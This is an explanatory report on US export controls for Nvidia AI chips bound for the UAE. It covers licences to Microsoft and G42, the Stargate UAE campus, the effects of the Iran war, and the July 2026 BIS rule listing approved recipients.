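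Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the think tank RAND, was concerned about the location itself. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), he expected US companies to remain the largest users of chips in the region, but asked how much control the United States would have over equipment "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". He also feared that Gulf subsidies would draw data centres out of the United States, as foreign subsidies had done with flat screens and solar panels.

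### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, who led the American side of the talks, dismissed fears that the chips would be diverted. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* quotes him arguing that AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks". Combs's *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal* reports that Sacks repeated the point in July 2025 and called the smuggling scenarios "blown wildly out of proportion".

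Sacks is right that it would be hard to move thousands of such racks out of a known site unnoticed. But as ChinaTalk objects, someone could remove the chips and leave the racks, so an inspector would have to look inside them. ChinaTalk also questions whether BIS has enough inspectors, citing a former head of the agency who said in 2022 that Commerce had only two people in China for site visits. That is weak evidence about the UAE, where most of the chips might be on one campus. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed a bill that would provide a more direct check by requiring location verification for the chips themselves.

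Counting racks does not stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely, which was largely legal for years. Law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that its export regulations did not cover computing power provided over the cloud. The Diffusion Rule would have partly addressed this through its customer lists and limits on training.

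BIS narrowed the gap in the same November 2026 rule that removed most of the Diffusion Rule. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is the computing power of about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s. To find violations, officials will need to know who a data centre's customers are and how much computing power each one uses.

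Inspections also can't settle who controls the chips in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy saw the threat of refusing future licences as Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. Inspections can't settle whether the United States should want so many chips abroad, either. Sacks argued that Huawei would fill the gap if American companies stayed away, but Just Security doubted that it could do so soon. Public reporting suggested that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips in 2025, too few even for China's own needs and fewer than the reported quota for the UAE.

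## Licences, deliveries and the July 2026 rule

For more than a year after Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE could import only as many advanced chips as BIS licensed, regardless of the figures negotiators had discussed. The 2025 licences with published quantities cover fewer than 50,000 chips. In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for a short list of recipients, without limiting how many chips they can import.

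### The wait for licences

BIS approved the first licences in September 2025, four months after the visit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* summarises a Wall Street Journal story that attributes the delay partly to Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted the UAE to finalise its investments in the United States before he allowed the chip exports. The wait frustrated Huang and several administration officials.

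Later events fit that account. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a reprint of an October Bloomberg story, cites a US official who said the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount. The licences covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle.

G42 waited longer for approval than Microsoft and Oracle, partly because of its ties to China. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that the approval followed months of negotiations that focused partly on China, and that the earlier licences for Microsoft and Oracle did not extend to Emirati companies. Brad Smith told Semafor that even Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE.

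### The licences of 2025

Microsoft says its September licences allow it to ship "the equivalent of 60,400 additional A100 chips" in the form of GB300s. A GB300 performs about eight times as many 8-bit operations a second as an A100, so this is roughly 7,500 GB300 GPUs. Fortune treated A100 equivalents as physical chips, as it had with the Biden-era figure, and reported more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, about eight times the physical number. Adding 60,400 to the 21,500 A100 equivalents already in the UAE would nearly quadruple Microsoft's computing power there, not nearly triple it as Semafor wrote.

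On 19 November 2025, G42 received its own approval. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

| Approval | Recipient | Amount as stated | GB300 GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | About 7,500 | About 19,000 |
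| By October 2025 | US customers, including Oracle | Several billion dollars' worth | Not stated | Not stated |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 35,000 | 87,500 |

The October licences may overlap with Microsoft's but probably cover many more chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), an entry in the group's directory of large data centres, puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts (MW) at $7.6 billion, or about $75,000 per GB300. At that price, several billion dollars would buy tens of thousands of GPUs.

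G42's 35,000 chips are about a third of its reported share for one year. They could have been a first instalment of that share, but the Commerce Department gave no yearly rate and did not mention a larger total. At 60,000 TPP per GB300, the approval still comes to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to the whole UAE for 2025 to 2027.

Hawkins's sources would not describe the security conditions, but G42 has disclosed some of its own plans. In February 2026 it announced a framework for controlling how its data centres use American chips, as The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) reports. Helberg, the State Department official, told a congressional hearing that month that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch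 its data centres*, this system should let US officials confirm that nobody is using G42's clusters to breach American export rules. If it works as Helberg described, it would address remote access better than counting server racks. But because G42 is building the system itself, the system's value depends on whether US officials can check the data independently.

### What has arrived and what stands on the site

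There is much less public evidence of the chips companies delivered than of the chips they were licensed to ship. The clearest case is Microsoft's 21,500 A100-equivalents, which arrived under Biden-era licences. No company or government seems to have published a count of the chips delivered under the 2025 approvals. According to TNW, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW of Stargate UAE online.

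The November approval would not have been enough to fill that space. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW will hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 100,000 GB300 GPUs, so the 35,000 approved in November would fill roughly 70 MW. The rest would have to come under licences for US companies, further approvals for G42, or the licence-free route that BIS opened in July.

Epoch AI combines satellite images with company disclosures and estimates of chip supply. Its images show workers clearing land for two buildings on 9 June 2025, and the same two buildings partly complete on 16 November 2025, with no clear sign of others. The November image is its latest, although it updated its page on the data centre on 18 November 2026. The page lists current capacity as zero and projects that both buildings will be running on 1 December 2026. Epoch AI estimated that date by comparing the buildings with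 a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman site but were going up faster. The Ajman site was due in December 2026, after a delay of more than a year.

The projection for the full 1 GW is more speculative. Epoch AI's median date is January 2028, when it expects the site to hold about 2 million H100-equivalents. In the optimistic case, work on eight more buildings starts at once in December 2025 and finishes by the third quarter of 2027. An image taken in November 2025 cannot show whether any of them was started. Epoch AI's page also mentions reported agreements under which G42 or Oracle could acquire 100,000 chips a year, but it repeats press accounts from May 2025 without confirming them.

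The first 200 MW had apparently not opened by mid-November 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), from 26 October, still gave 2026 as the expected start of operations, as did IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release of 17 November. No opening seems to have been announced by early December. Epoch AI's figure of zero is weak evidence on this point because its last image is a year old.

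Electricity may limit later phases. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### The war with Iran

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report republished by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

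In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. Two sources expected the 1 GW first phase to go ahead with extra protection from aerial attack. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" but that the project's details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

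State-backed companies kept building the campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war, according to people familiar with the project cited in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

If the UAE does spread the data centres out, it will also weaken Sacks's argument that inspections would be easy, which was strongest when most of the chips were going to a single site. Inspectors would find it harder to check a dozen sites, some of them underground or used by the military. But it would also be harder for a state to combine all the chips into one training cluster.

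### How the July 2026 rule works

The war with Iran helped the UAE's case in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change on 10 July in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the campaign against Iran. It also said the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to match its own data centres with investment in American ones.

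The rule changes the UAE's country groups but makes an exception for AI chips. BIS removed the UAE from Country Group D:3, which covers chemical and biological concerns, and from D:4, the missile-related group that had brought it under the 2023 chip controls. It then added the UAE to the favoured group A:5. That change alone would have ended the licence requirement for most advanced chips going to the UAE.

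BIS states in the Federal Register that it will keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, except where the "ultimate consignee and all end users" are on Supplement No. 8, a new list of approved recipients. The ultimate consignee is the party that finally receives the goods. BIS applied the same exception to a class of less powerful AI chips.

The list has three parts. It also covers License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a separate privilege that lets approved recipients import some military, space and other sensitive goods without a licence.

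| Recipients | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to Oracle, which installs them in a G42 building for OpenAI to use. Oracle, G42 and OpenAI are all on the list, so nobody needs a licence. If Nvidia sells the same chips to an Emirati bank for its own data centre, it needs a licence. It also needs one to sell to a state-owned oil company, because the approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees.

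Other companies can ask to join. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no stated role in these decisions, although some Pentagon officials had criticised G42.

The rule doesn't set an annual number of chips or divide them between G42 and US companies, so a listed company could import 10,000 chips in a year or 500,000. BIS estimated that the additional exceptions would save exporters about 50 licence applications a year across all types of goods, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Each chip application also has to state the shipment's total computing power, so BIS loses an easy way to keep count when exporters no longer have to apply. It may be able to reconstruct some of the total from export filings, but outsiders will find that harder.

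### The dispute over the rule

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, correctly reported that only the government and approved companies would have licence-free access to the chips. Some coverage made the change sound broader, and a reader who saw only that the UAE had joined group A:5 could easily have assumed that anyone in the country could now buy them.

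MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, also gained less than the companies on the list. BIS wrote that it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX to export semiconductors and servers to the UAE, but exporters still have to apply. That sentence drew much of the political criticism because of MGX's links to the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a copy of a CNBC story, reports that Senator Warren attacked the decision and called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks.

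*American National Security for Sale*, by the Senate Banking Democrats, had described the financial links in more detail a few months earlier. According to that document, entities associated with Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, agreed four days before the January 2025 inauguration to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

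The Democrats cite ten decisions that benefited the UAE and write that these raise "the possibility of" a pay-to-play scheme. Their case rests mainly on timing and overlapping personnel, which establish a serious conflict of interest but do not show that the payment bought the chips. One of the ten, a preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips that they say the US announced in May 2025, was only reported in the press. Asked about World Liberty at the February hearing, Helberg said the criticism assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He called this untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips. His answer fits the administration's general policy but does not explain why G42 in particular got onto the list.

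The Democrats also repeat an allegation that G42 gave China US technology that improved its missiles. Their source is an October 2025 Financial Times article, whose headline attributes the claim to Biden-era intelligence officials and refers to "UAE technology". If true, the allegation is a stronger reason to distrust G42 than its former use of Huawei equipment, but it is not evidence that G42 passed on AI chips. Helberg told the hearing that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties to China.

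The rule makes oversight harder, whatever the motive for it. BIS can no longer review listed companies' shipments and set conditions before they leave, and it is unclear whether the conditions on G42's November 2025 approval apply to chips it buys without a licence. BIS says it has an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to prevent diversion. However, one officer can do little to monitor hundreds of thousands of chips, so oversight depends heavily on the companies' own reporting.

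Listed companies must still follow BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users. These should stop them from importing chips for a prohibited weapons programme, for example, and may also limit remote access by China. BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies looks like one of these restrictions. If so, G42 and the eight US companies would have to follow it too. The requirement did not exist when the July rule came out, so the critics had a stronger case on remote access then than they have now.

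Core42 argued that the change would improve security. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that the company's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed what he considered inaccurate commentary on the decision. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the new status as part of a wider alliance and compares it with that of India, which also became a Major Defense Partner before joining A:5.

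### G42's April 2027 deadline

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS writes that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. It does not define a US company, which could mean one registered in the United States, headquartered there, or mostly owned by Americans. The explanation suggests that converting would be enough to keep the approval, but under the note attached to the list, even a converted G42 would seem to need a notice from BIS before the deadline. If the approval lapsed, exporters could still apply for licences to supply G42, as they did before July.

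In mid-July, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*, 2026). On 4 September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary of that report, another possibility was a new company in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. No sale or conversion seems to have followed by early December 2026.

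TNW argues that American ownership attracts G42 because, unlike a licence, it would not need renewing. This is only partly true because BIS could remove an American-owned G42 from the list or change the rule again. A majority sale would also leave questions about control, since Sheikh Tahnoon might remain chairman and the UAE might keep special rights over a company it relies on for government computing. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, but BIS evidently did not consider that enough to make it a US company.
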